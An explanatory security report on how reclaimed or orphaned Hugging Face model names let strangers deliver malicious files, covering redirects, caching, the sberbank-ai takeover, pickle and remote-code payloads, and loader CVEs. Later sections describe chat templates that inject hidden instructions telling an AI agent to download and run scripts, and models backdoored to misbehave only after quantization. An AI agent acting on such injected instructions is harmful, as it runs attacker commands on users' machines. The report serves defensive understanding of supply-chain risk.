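# Reuse of model names after a repository is deleted or transferred

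## How software loads a model by its name

Many programs download an AI model from a public website by a name of the form Author/ModelName. If the author deletes or renames their account, someone else can sometimes register the old author name and publish different files under the same model name. Programs that still use that name then download the new owner's files. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this security problem Model Namespace Reuse and demonstrated it in 2025 on model services run by Google and Microsoft.

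The weakness lies in an ordinary routine that runs every time a program turns a name into a set of files.

### Hubs, repositories and names

A hub is a public site that stores models and serves them for download. The largest is Hugging Face (hereafter "the hub"). It held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, when Düzgün scanned them all for malicious files (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reported just over 2.1 million, so the number has since grown by more than half. It also describes smaller hubs, including Kaggle Models, which belongs to Google, and PyTorch Hub, which stores no models itself and fetches them from the code-sharing site GitHub.

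The hub keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a full record of its changes, using git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Most of a model repository's size comes from its weights, the numbers set by training, which can take up from a few hundred megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes. A small configuration file describes the structure of the network. Language models also need a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on, and chat models usually come with a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Most repositories also have a README file, which the hub displays as the "model card", and some contain Python code.

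A repository's full name has two parts. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* defines it as a namespace followed by a repository name, with a slash between them. The namespace is the author part, and it belongs to one user or organization. In `julien-c/EsperBERTo-small`, a small language model for Esperanto, the namespace is `julien-c`. The whole string is the model identifier, and it is what developers type into their code. (A few early models, such as `bert-base-uncased`, had identifiers with no author part, and older Hugging Face documentation lists these as valid.)

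No two accounts can hold the same namespace at once, so an identifier is unique at any given moment, but there is no guarantee that it will always refer to the same repository.

### One call, from name to running model

Python programs usually load a model with a single line from Hugging Face's Transformers library, `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName")`. This call involves three steps.

The library first builds a web address from the model's identifier, the name of the file it needs and a version, then requests the headers for that address without the file itself. If the developer hasn't given a version, the library uses `main`, the default according to the Transformers documentation page *Auto Classes*. The hub finds the repository currently at that identifier, following a redirect if the repository has moved, and by default selects the latest version on `main`. It returns an identifying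 code for that version, a fingerprint of the file's content and the file's size.

The library then compares the reply with the files already on disk and downloads whatever is missing. Because a model consists of several files, an update partway through the download could in principle leave the program with a new configuration and old weights. To prevent this, Transformers tries to find out early which exact version `main` stands for and uses that version in the later steps of the call, according to an answer in Hugging Face Forums' *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* (2026). This protects only a single call, because the next one starts again from the name.

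Finally, the library reads the configuration, builds a network of the right shape and fills in the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, `from_pretrained` loads weights in safetensors, a format that holds only data, rather than the older pickle format when both are available. The page describes pickle as insecure. Code from the repository can run at this point, depending on the format and the developer's settings.

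None of the three steps checks who owns the name. The encrypted connection establishes that the reply comes from Hugging Face's servers. For a private repository, the library sends an access token, which identifies the person downloading, not the publisher. The file size helps to catch a broken transfer. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that the library treats a reply as a failure if it lacks a version code, a content fingerprint or a size. But all of these values come from the hub, and they describe whichever repository has the name at the time of the request. If the repository has a new owner, the values match the new owner's files.

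The library also cannot check ownership from the call, which contains the author's name as text but no signature, account number or record of who held the name when the developer wrote the line.

### Branches, commits and commit hashes

The version code in the hub's reply is a commit hash. A commit is one saved state of a whole repository. Each time an author uploads a change, git records a new commit and computes a hash for it, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters derived from the files' content and history. Changing a single character in a file produces a different hash, so each hash identifies one exact version.

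A branch is a label attached to a commit. When an author uploads a new version to `main`, the label moves from the old commit to the new one. Authors use another kind of label, a tag, to mark a release. Hugging Face's software can list these labels with the commits they currently point to. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, which uses a large collection of source code called `bigcode/the-stack`, the branch `main` points to a commit whose hash begins 18edc159, and the tag `v1.0` points to one whose hash begins c37a8cd1. Tags normally stay on the same commit, but the guide also describes functions for creating and deleting them, so an owner can delete a tag and create one with the same name on another commit.

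A name without a version therefore depends on two links, either of which can change. The hub maintains the link from the identifier to a repository, and the repository's owner controls the link from `main` to a commit. The link to a commit changes often, as owners correct configuration files, replace weights with better ones, and rewrite model cards. Most developers who leave out the version want these updates or at least don't mind them. The link to a repository changes much less often, when a repository moves to a new address or a different account takes over the namespace.

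The two kinds of change look the same to the program because in both cases the hub answers the same request with a different commit hash than before. To load a particular version, a developer can include its commit hash in the call, which is known as pinning.

### The local cache

Downloading several gigabytes at every start would be slow, so the library keeps a copy of what it has fetched. How this cache behaves determines what a running system does when a repository disappears and when another one takes its place.

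Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a layout in which each repository has one folder named after its identifier, such as `models--julien-c--EsperBERTo-small` for the Esperanto model. Inside, a text file called `main` holds the commit hash that the `main` branch pointed to when the library last downloaded from it. Other subfolders hold the downloaded files and one directory for each commit. In the documentation's example, two commits of the Esperanto model have different README files but share a 321-megabyte weight file, which the cache stores once. Several other programs use this layout, including the model runner llama.cpp and Hugging Face's libraries for Rust, Swift and JavaScript.

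The folder name identifies the author only by name. If two people hold the same namespace one after the other and both publish a model called EsperBERTo-small, their files end up in the same folder.

Even when the library has a copy on disk, it sends the request for headers to the hub again on each call, unless the developer has turned on offline mode or asked for a specific commit that is already in the cache. If the hub returns the commit hash that the cache already has, the library uses the files on disk. If the hash is different, the library downloads every file whose content has changed and writes the new hash into `main`. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* gives an example in which `main` contains `aaaaaa` at first, then `bbbbbb` after the author updates the branch and the library next downloads from it. The older files stay on disk, since the cache never deletes anything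 on its own, but a call that gives only the name no longer loads them.

To decide whether a version is newer, the library only checks whether two strings differ. It does not check whether the second commit descends from the first, although git records this. The library therefore treats a repository with no shared history as an update.

When the repository is missing, the result depends on whether the machine has a cached copy. Without one, the user gets an error, but it is ambiguous because the hub gives the same response for a repository that doesn't exist and for a private one the user can't access. If there is a copy, the current download function treats "repository not found" much as it treats a lost connection. It looks up the last commit hash it stored for `main`, finds the matching file and returns it. With the default cache, it does this without any warning. If the developer has chosen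 a separate download folder, the library logs a message that it could not reach the hub and is using the existing file. The call fails despite the copy only if it explicitly forces a fresh download.

The downtime that Unit 42 describes after a model's author is gone will affect new installations and containers that start with an empty disk. But a long-running server with a filled cache may show no symptom, and its operators have no particular reason to look at the model's page. If a new owner later registers the name and uploads files under the same file names, the server's next call gets a valid reply with an unfamiliar commit hash, which the library handles like any other update.

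If the repository exists but lacks the requested version or file, the library raises an error instead of searching the cache for a substitute.

### Model catalogs

Many organizations rent hosted models from a cloud provider instead of writing a `from_pretrained` call. The provider offers a model catalog, a list of models that a customer can deploy in a few clicks. To deploy a model, the provider starts a machine or container, called an endpoint, puts the model on it and lets the customer's software send it requests. Google's catalog is the Model Garden in Vertex AI, and Microsoft has one in Azure AI Foundry. Both list the company's own models alongside many from Hugging Face.

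For those models, the catalog entry uses the model's identifier on the hub. Unit 42 shows the screen for `distilbert/distilgpt2`, a compact text generator. The customer selects the model, chooses where to run it and presses a button, and Vertex AI deploys it. The name still has to lead to a repository and the files still have to load, but this happens on the provider's infrastructure and at the customer's expense. Someone at the provider chose which names to list. The customer may not notice that Hugging Face is involved, particularly when requesting the model through Google's own programming tools.

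Listing a model in a catalog makes it look vetted, and some real vetting does take place. Vertex AI puts a green check mark beside certain Hugging Face models to show that Google has verified they can be deployed on the service. The check mark does not cover the identity of the account behind the model's name.

Catalogs can also take models from one another. Kaggle hosts models uploaded by its users and also offers thousands that originate on Hugging Face, so a name on the hub may reach a user through a site that the original author never dealt with. How much this matters depends on when the intermediary fetches the files. A catalog that makes its own copy relies on the name only when copying, while one that fetches the files from the hub for each deployment relies on it every time, possibly years after anyone at the provider last looked at the author's account.

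## What happens to a name after deletion, renaming or transfer

While an author keeps an account, that account owns the namespace, and requests for model identifiers in it return the author's files. If the author moves a model to another address, the hub redirects requests from the old identifier to the new one. If the author gives up the namespace, the old identifier becomes an orphaned name, which programs still request even though nobody owns the namespace. Once somebody else registers the namespace, the identifier becomes a reclaimed name, and the new owner chooses which files it returns.

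The server's response to a request for an orphaned name depends on whether the author moved the model before giving up the account. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Unit 42's report on the problem, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) distinguish the two cases by status code, the three-digit number a web server puts on each reply. If the model was not moved, the server returns a 404, which means it found nothing at the address. If the model was moved, the server returns a 307, which directs the software to another address, where it repeats the request without involving the user.

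| State of the name | Who holds the namespace | What a request returns | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | The author | The author's files | Nothing unusual |
| Redirected | The author | 307, then the same model from its new address | Nothing, unless they look at the address |
| Orphaned, model deleted | Nobody | 404 | An error, or nothing if the machine has a cached copy |
| Orphaned, model moved | Nobody | 307, then the same model from its new address | Nothing, unless they look at the address |
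| Reclaimed | A new owner | The new owner's files, once a repository with the same model name exists | Nothing, unless the new files fail or behave differently |

A name can skip some of these states. For example, when an author deletes an account and its models, the models' names go directly from owned to orphaned.

### When the account and its models disappear

Suppose an organization called TarnAudio publishes `TarnAudio/birdcall`, a model that identifies birds from recordings. A phone app's servers and a university's monitoring station both load it by name. TarnAudio then runs out of money and deletes its account, which also deletes the model.

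Every request for `TarnAudio/birdcall` now returns a 404. The next time the app's developers build a container with an empty disk, the build fails. They learn that the model is gone and switch to another. The monitoring station keeps running on its cached copy, so nobody at the university has a reason to investigate.

Unit 42 found that when a user or organization leaves Hugging Face, its name returns to a pool of available names, so a stranger can create a new organization called TarnAudio. The station's requests still fail at first because the new organization has no model called `birdcall`. Once the stranger publishes a repository with that name, the requests succeed and the station downloads the new files as an update. Other users whose installations had been failing may see them work again and assume the hub had a temporary fault.

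Private repositories return a 404, as do models whose owner deleted them but kept the account, so a 404 does not prove that a name is free to register. The author's page is a better guide. If Hugging Face has no user or organization with the author's name, the namespace has no owner, although Hugging Face may still have blocked it from registration.

### When the model moves first

Suppose instead that a larger organization, CorvidWorks, acquires TarnAudio. An administrator transfers the model to `CorvidWorks/birdcall`, and the hub redirects requests for the old identifier. According to Unit 42, the redirect works on the website, in the hub's programming interfaces and in the common libraries. The app and the monitoring station keep working without any code changes, which is the purpose of the redirect.

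The redirect from `TarnAudio/birdcall` is safe as long as the TarnAudio account exists, even if it is empty, because only its members can create a repository under that name. But the administrators delete the empty organization because it looks like clutter. Users notice nothing, since the old identifier still returns a 307 that leads to the right model.

From that moment anyone can register TarnAudio and publish a new `birdcall`. The hub then has both a real repository and a redirect for the same address, and it serves the repository. CorvidWorks's model is still online and unchanged, but programs that use the old name no longer reach it.

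Giving a new repository precedence over an old redirect lets owners reuse their own former addresses, as they reasonably expect to. If redirects always took precedence, nobody could reuse a renamed repository's former address, not even its owner. In the forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, an owner had renamed a repository, deleted it under its new name and created another at the original address, but the owner's browser kept going to the deleted one. Hugging Face replied that the browser had cached the old redirect and that the company had released a change to prevent this. Giving the new repository precedence becomes dangerous only when the account at the old address belongs to somebody else.

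Published descriptions differ slightly on when the redirect stops. Unit 42 writes that registering the old namespace breaks it. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, it stops later, when the new owner uploads a model with the same name. If registration alone broke the redirect, users would get errors until the upload. But an attacker can register the namespace and upload a model within minutes, so the errors would rarely last long enough to alert anyone.

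### Why the redirect hides the problem

After a deletion, each installation that fails with a 404 gives a developer a reason to remove the dead name, so some of the programs that relied on it have stopped using it by the time a stranger registers it. After a transfer, the redirect keeps the old name working and developers have no such reason to remove it. All the programs that used `TarnAudio/birdcall` before the transfer may still be using it when a stranger registers the name. SC Media adds that the hijacked version may draw less suspicion because there was no downtime before it appeared.

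By web convention, a 307 redirect marks a temporary move, so the software sends its next request to the old address again. The developer's code keeps the old name, and each new call depends on the redirect still being there.

A developer who does check on the model will probably be reassured, because a search for `birdcall` finds it under CorvidWorks, with a maintained page and recent updates. The stranger can also copy the real model from there and publish it at the old address with additions, so the model at that address still identifies birds correctly. After a deletion, the stranger would need to have kept a copy or find one elsewhere.

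Unit 42 lists two signs that a transferred name is open to registration: the hub redirects to a different author, and the old author no longer exists on Hugging Face. Users have to look for these signs, and both disappear when a stranger reclaims the name, because the redirect stops and the author's page exists again. A reply in the 2026 forum thread *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model* reports that, under Hugging Face's documentation, a moved repository keeps its download count and likes, so a reclaimed page should start from zero. A person might notice this on the page of a well-known model, but a program that calls `from_pretrained` doesn't check likes.

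### Which events free a namespace

Deleting or transferring a repository can leave an old identifier without its original files, and so can deleting or renaming an account. Only deleting or renaming an account lets strangers register the namespace.

An owner who deletes a single repository keeps the namespace. Requests for the deleted model return a 404. Only the owner, or an organization member with write access, can put something else at that address, and users were already trusting those people.

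Transferring a repository also leaves the old namespace with the old account. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, users can move a model into an organization where they have write or administrator rights. Moving one between two organizations requires administrator rights in the first and at least write rights in the second. To transfer a model directly from one individual user to another, users must email the company. A transfer sets up a redirect, which becomes a problem only if the old account is later deleted or renamed.

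Deleting an account frees the namespace, whether or not the models have moved elsewhere. Deleting an organization used to take longer. In the older forum thread *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, several people could not delete an organization themselves and asked Hugging Face employees to do it.

Renaming an account is the easiest event to misjudge, because the owner loses nothing visible. The account, its models and its followers are all still there under the new name. The old name, however, no longer belongs to the account, and its model identifiers become orphaned names with working redirects. An owner can reach this position without deleting anything. (Changing an organization's display name has no such effect. An organization has one name for show and another that forms part of its web address, and only the second is the namespace.)

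A case from December 2024 shows how renaming an account frees its old name. MaxwellMeyer, a forum user, had renamed a personal account PramaLLC and then wanted that name for his company's organization. He could not rename the account again, because the hub allows personal accounts only one change. A Hugging Face employee renamed it for him and told him that the organization could now take the name. The same person held the old name and wanted to reuse it, so the case doesn't show how the company would treat a stranger. The limit on renaming does little to stop attackers, because they can open a new account under the name they want.

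Renaming used to be more disruptive for users. In 2021, in *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, an employee warned an organization that the hub had no redirects for renamed organizations, so anyone using its models would have to update the addresses. The 2026 forum thread *How to change your username* describes a 2022 case in which an old identifier worked in a browser and in git but failed in `from_pretrained`. Hugging Face's developers merged a related fix in August 2022. These errors made people correct old names. Now that redirects work smoothly, developers can leave an old name in their code for years.

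Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts, are an exception to the rule that deleting a repository frees nothing. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each Space gets its own web address, formed by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen. A Space called `TarnAudio/birdcall-demo` would have the address `tarnaudio-birdcall-demo.hf.space`. But account names can contain hyphens too, so a stranger could register an account called `TarnAudio-birdcall` and create a Space called `demo`, whose name converts to the same address. While the first Space exists, the hub adds random characters to the second one's address. If TarnAudio deletes its Space, the stranger can take the original address, even though TarnAudio still has its account. Websites that had embedded TarnAudio's demonstration would then display the stranger's page.

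This exception does not give the stranger control of `TarnAudio/birdcall` or any other TarnAudio model, because it affects web addresses, while `from_pretrained` uses the model identifier. Deletions are still common enough for the exception to matter. Gu and colleagues counted 5,069 deleted Spaces over 30 days in April and May 2025.

### AIJacking and the sberbank-ai takeover

Legit Security, which sells tools for securing software development, found the problem about two years before Unit 42. It published its work in October 2023, and Security Boulevard reposted it that month as *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023). The company called the attack AIJacking, after RepoJacking, a similar attack in which a stranger takes over the old name of a renamed account or project on a code-sharing site.

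The researchers first tested this on their own account. They renamed `high-rep-account` to `new-high-rep-account`, and the hub redirected requests from the old name to the new one. They then created another account and found that the old name was available.

To find real cases, the researchers needed to know which model names had existed in the past. Hugging Face had no public record of this, so they used the Wayback Machine, an archive of dated web pages that had copies of the hub's model listings going back to 2020. They collected the model names from several dates, adjusting their program whenever the site's design had changed. They then requested every model at its old address and, where the hub redirected them, checked whether the account had changed its name.

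This search found tens of vulnerable accounts. Legit Security suspected that the real number was much higher, because the archive had not saved every page. Legit Security also looked only for redirects, so it would have missed accounts that had disappeared along with their models and returned a 404. Unit 42's later work covered those too.

The company's researchers then registered one of the names they had found, `sberbank-ai`. It was the former name of `ai-forever`, an account that publishes models from the Russian bank Sber. The models in that account had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

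That download count shows that the models were popular, but it doesn't measure how many people the takeover could have reached. It covers the whole account, including downloads under the new name, and one machine can download a model many times. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reported a stronger claim from Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, that attackers could quickly have corrupted hundreds of thousands of developers' applications. The download count isn't enough to estimate how many applications were at risk. The takeover does show that a stranger could register the former name of a widely used account.

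Legit Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and suggested that it retire freed names, meaning block them permanently, as GitHub already did. Hugging Face replied that it had an internal mechanism for popular names. According to The Information, this mechanism was automatic for the most popular models and datasets, and the company had to retire less popular names by hand. Caspi doubted that this could keep up with the number of names. Hugging Face declined to comment to The Information.

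The automatic mechanism had not blocked `sberbank-ai`. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had added the name to its blocklist manually because of their report. It is unclear why the mechanism missed the name. The account's downloads may have been below the threshold, or the account may have been renamed before the mechanism existed. Hugging Face did not respond further, and Legit Security could not tell whether the company had since changed the mechanism.

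The manual block protected users of one old name but did not change the general rule that an account's former name becomes available unless Hugging Face has retired it.

### Whether freed names can still be registered

The 2025 takeovers on Google's and Microsoft's services depended on registering names that former owners had given up, so such names could still be registered two years after Legit Security's report. Unit 42 discussed the problem with all three companies before publishing in September 2025 and concluded that the risk still existed.

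Gu and colleagues state in a June 2026 paper that Hugging Face allows people to reuse deleted account names, and one of the attacks they describe depends on this. The attacker guesses a name that an organization is likely to want, for example because the organization already uses it on GitHub. The attacker registers the name on Hugging Face, creates a private Space and obtains an access token for it that lasts 24 hours, then deletes both the Space and the account. If the organization registers the name and creates a Space with the same name as the attacker's before the token expires, the token gives the attacker access to the organization's Space. If the token expires first, the attacker repeats the process to get a new one.

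For this to work, the hub must let somebody register a deleted name again within a day, so any waiting period must be shorter than that, at least for new and unused names. We can infer little from this about the names of popular accounts, which the blocklist is supposed to cover.

Some of these findings may be out of date, because the paper's data run from September 2024 to December 2025 and some of its tests may date from then too. Gu and colleagues report that Hugging Face has since fixed several of the problems they found, but they do not list the reuse of account names among the fixes. Hugging Face could stop the token attack by cancelling old tokens, without changing its rule on names. They still recommend that hubs restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does.

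Hugging Face's *Changelog* has five entries from the weeks around the paper's publication (28 May to 30 June 2026), and none concerns account names. This is only weak evidence that the handling of names did not change, since a company could extend an internal blocklist without announcing it.

Hugging Face's public documentation doesn't settle the matter either. In *How to change your username*, a forum user who checked it in 2026 found a promise of redirects for individual repositories, but nothing on whether the hub reserves an organization's old name or for how long. By contrast, GitHub's *Renaming an organization* tells owners that their old name becomes available for others to claim.

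Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that strangers can still register freed names on Hugging Face unless the company has retired them. Outsiders do not know how popular a name must be before the automatic system retires it. A missing author page looks the same whether the name is blocked or free, so someone has to try to register a name to find out whether it is available.

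## What an attacker can deliver through a reclaimed name

When a program downloads files from a name's new owner, the harm depends on what the files contain and how the program handles them. Some files can run code on the user's machine with the same permissions as the program that loaded the model. That code can read the program's data and credentials, use its graphics cards or open a connection to the attacker, as Unit 42 did on cloud endpoints in 2025. Other files run no code but change the model's answers.

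### Pickle weight files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which Python carries out when a program loads the file. Some instructions import a function from a Python library, and others call it. Ordinary model files use these instructions to rebuild arrays of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, which run while the file is loading, before the program has a working model.

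This causes harm only if the program opens a pickle file and does not effectively restrict what the file can import.

The new owner has some control over whether the program opens a pickle file. Transformers loads safetensors by default when a repository contains both formats, but the new owner chooses which formats to upload. If the old `TarnAudio/birdcall` had both, the new owner can upload only pickle, and a program that accepts either format will open it.

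The restrictions depend on the software. When PyTorch's `weights_only` setting is on, Digregorio and colleagues explain, the interpreter rebuilds only arrays of numbers and simple values, and cannot import other modules. The setting is now on by default, but Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) showed in *ShadowPickle* that an attacker can defeat it. A developer who wants to load a complete saved model, and not just its weights, has to turn it off. In scikit-learn, a library for smaller statistical models, the pickle-based ways of saving a model have no such restriction. TensorFlow's SavedModel, which is a different format from pickle, can also run arbitrary code by design.

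Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with the antivirus program ClamAV, checks pickle files for suspicious imports, and uses scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Malicious pickle files still get through. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool called ModelShield that runs each model and records what it does to the operating system. They tried it on 105,000 models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and it found 41 malicious ones. PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's own pickle check, detected 56% of the 41. Three other scanners detected 29%, 80% and 93%. (These shares cover only the models that ModelShield itself caught.)

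Ali and Case class two of the 41 as real-world malware. One posed as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, with no weights. The file gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The repository stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads. When the researchers found it, every scanner on its page either reported no issue or had not yet run.

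### Remote code and an old decision to trust

Some models use an architecture that the loading library doesn't include. Their repositories contain Python files that define it, and the configuration file specifies which of them the library should load. This code, called remote code, can do anything that Python can do.

Hugging Face's libraries require the user's permission before they run code from a model repository. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows the error that appears when a user first loads a repository containing such code. The message includes the file's name, a link for reading it, and an instruction to pass the argument `trust_remote_code=True`. The code can do harm only if the user has turned this setting on. The format of the weights makes no difference, because the code can run before the library reads any weights.

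The setting records that the developer agreed to run the code, but not whose code they read or which version. Suppose an engineer at the university read TarnAudio's Python files in 2024, found them harmless and added `trust_remote_code=True` to the monitoring station's program. That decision was reasonable, but after a stranger reclaims the name, the same line runs the stranger's files.

When Transformers downloads a new version of a code file, it can print a warning that advises the user to check the file for malicious additions and to pin a version. It then runs the code anyway. On a server, the warning ends up in a log, where it is easy to miss.

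If the setting is off, a new owner who adds remote code will normally cause an error and draw attention to the change. An attacker would therefore do better to target orphaned names whose original model needed remote code, because users of that model had to turn the setting on.

A campaign in autumn 2026 relied on the same setting. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security found under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small Qwen2 models for testing and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some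 versions also gave the attacker remote access.

Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners did not flag the repository because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful code was in an ordinary Python file. Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version could break out of its container and take over the host server.

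By 28 October, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads. Pluto Security warned that this is not the number of infected servers. A download does nothing if the user leaves remote code off. Attackers can also inflate the count. A fake copy of an OpenAI model showed more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure the security company HiddenLayer judged almost certainly artificial (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*).

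There is better evidence that the `qwen2-tiny` campaign infected some machines. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

The attacker apparently used ordinary accounts, not reclaimed names, and so had to persuade people to choose an unknown author's model and allow its code to run. With a reclaimed name, some users would already have chosen the model and allowed its code.

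Scanners missed a similar model in November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found a fake Llama model whose Python files stole credentials. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model, which had no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

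### Flaws that let code run without permission

Until spring 2026, Hugging Face's diffusers library could run remote code even when users left `trust_remote_code` off, which should have prevented it. The library is for models that generate images, video and audio, and has roughly 7 million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, published the details of the flaw in July 2026.

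Diffusers loaded a model in two steps. While downloading the files, it checked whether the repository would run its own code, and if so, stopped unless the user had allowed this. It then worked out from the downloaded files which code to import, and imported it without repeating the check. An attacker therefore only needed a file that the import step would treat as code but the earlier check would miss.

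Zaban and Shani found two ways to do this:

- **CVE-2026-44827.** When a program asked for no custom code, the import step still looked for a code file under a certain default name. The download step did not check for that name. Whoever controlled the repository could add such a file and leave everything else alone, and the model would still work normally.
- **CVE-2026-45804.** The library fetched the configuration file and the remaining files in separate requests. An attacker could change the configuration between the two, after the check had passed. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, so the attack would catch only a small share of a popular model's downloads. It also needed a machine that did not yet have the files in its cache.

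(A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities.)

The GitHub user Vancir reported three more routes, tracked together as CVE-2026-44513. The first affected programs that load a model from one repository and its pipeline, the code that runs the generation, from another. The library looked for the pipeline file in the model's repository, didn't find it, and let the load continue. The second affected programs that load the model from disk and only the pipeline from the hub. The check never ran because there was no model to download. The third involved code files in a model folder already on the user's disk.

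A program that loads its pipeline separately from its model may depend on an orphaned name only for the pipeline. If a stranger reclaims that name, the program would import the stranger's code even if the model comes from an author who still has their account or from the user's own disk.

According to the entry *CVE-2026-44513* in the OSV vulnerability database, the code ran even if the program explicitly set `trust_remote_code=False`. Hugging Face fixed the flaws with diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026. That version makes the check where the library loads the code, so no route can bypass it.

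Transformers had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which Pluto Security disclosed on 4 June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that an attacker only had to put the payload in a model's configuration file for an ordinary `from_pretrained` call to run it. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

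Up-to-date libraries block these particular attacks. But a program that still uses an orphaned name may well be unmaintained, and unmaintained programs tend to have old libraries. All diffusers versions before 0.38.0 are vulnerable, while the Transformers flaw is more recent and does not affect versions before 4.56.0.

### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file holds a list of arrays and the numbers in them. It contains no instructions, so opening it does not run code, whereas opening a pickle file can. The format also leaves no room for extra data at the end. Düzgün notes that the loader rejects a file if the listed arrays do not fill it exactly.

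This protection covers only the weight file. Safetensors does not store the code that runs the model. That code usually comes from the installed library, but it can come from Python files in the same repository, which carry all the risks of remote code. An attacker could exploit the Transformers flaw through the configuration file, which a safetensors model also needs.

The safetensors format also doesn't verify who produced the weights or whether they are the ones the user expects. A new owner can publish a valid safetensors file that contains altered weights or is accompanied by a malicious chat template.

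### Chat templates

A chat template arranges a conversation for the model to read. It can also contain conditions and add its own text, which the chat window normally doesn't show. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format keep the template in a separate file. GGUF, a format used by programs such as llama.cpp, packs the whole model into one file, including the template.

A hostile template can insert an instruction that the model treats as part of the conversation, without breaking into the computer. Programs written in C++ run templates in a restricted engine with no access to Python, which stops a template from starting another program but not from inserting text. The inserted text causes harm if the program uses the repository's template, the model follows it, and a person or another program acts on the result. An AI agent that can run commands is the most exposed, because it may act without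 anyone reading the instruction.

In 2025, Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed how instructions can be hidden in GGUF templates. Düzgün also cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, who tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of their templates did nothing until a trigger phrase appeared.

In November 2026, Düzgün found such templates in real attacks. The scan of all public models on the hub, published on the site Malspark, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Three came from an account called `timdedid`. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template in these three models inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

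The other two, from an account called `Mir2k`, combined a template with a hidden program. GGUF loaders ignore anything after the last array of weights, and the attacker had put a Windows remote-control program there. The templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November, days after uploading the models, the attacker replaced both with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user ran that command in PowerShell, a Windows command line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

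The five models had a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November, though Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. People who downloaded a model were not necessarily harmed, because loading the files does nothing by itself (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model*, 2026). Copies of the `Mir2k` models from before 26 November have the hidden program but lack the template that triggers it. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of the live files. Hugging Face later disabled the five models (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026), but a copy was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

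The delay used in the `Mir2k` campaign would also work well with a reclaimed name. A new owner could publish an exact copy of the old model, let users and scanners find nothing wrong, and change the template weeks later. Programs that load the model by name would receive the change as an update.

### Altered weights

An attacker can also retrain the model. The stranger who reclaims `TarnAudio/birdcall` could train it to recognize every species except one. The university's records would then make it look as if that bird had left the area. A malware scanner would not detect the change, because the file is a valid set of numbers and the attack runs no code. Tests on ordinary recordings would also pass unless the recordings included the missing species.

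The harm in this case depends on somebody relying on the model's output. A misidentified bird matters little to a hobbyist, but more to an agency deciding where to allow building. Harm from a model that filters spam or writes software also depends on someone relying on it, and the attacker might want such a model to fail only on certain inputs.

Tests of a full-size model can miss a harmful change that appears only after the model is compressed. Many users run models compressed by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Researchers have trained language models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after conversion to common GGUF quantized formats.

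Weights can also conceal malware. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote a malicious program into the least significant bits of a model's weights. A file altered this way could pass the length check in safetensors because it has no extra bytes. But the hidden program does nothing until other code extracts it, so the attacker still needs a way to run code.

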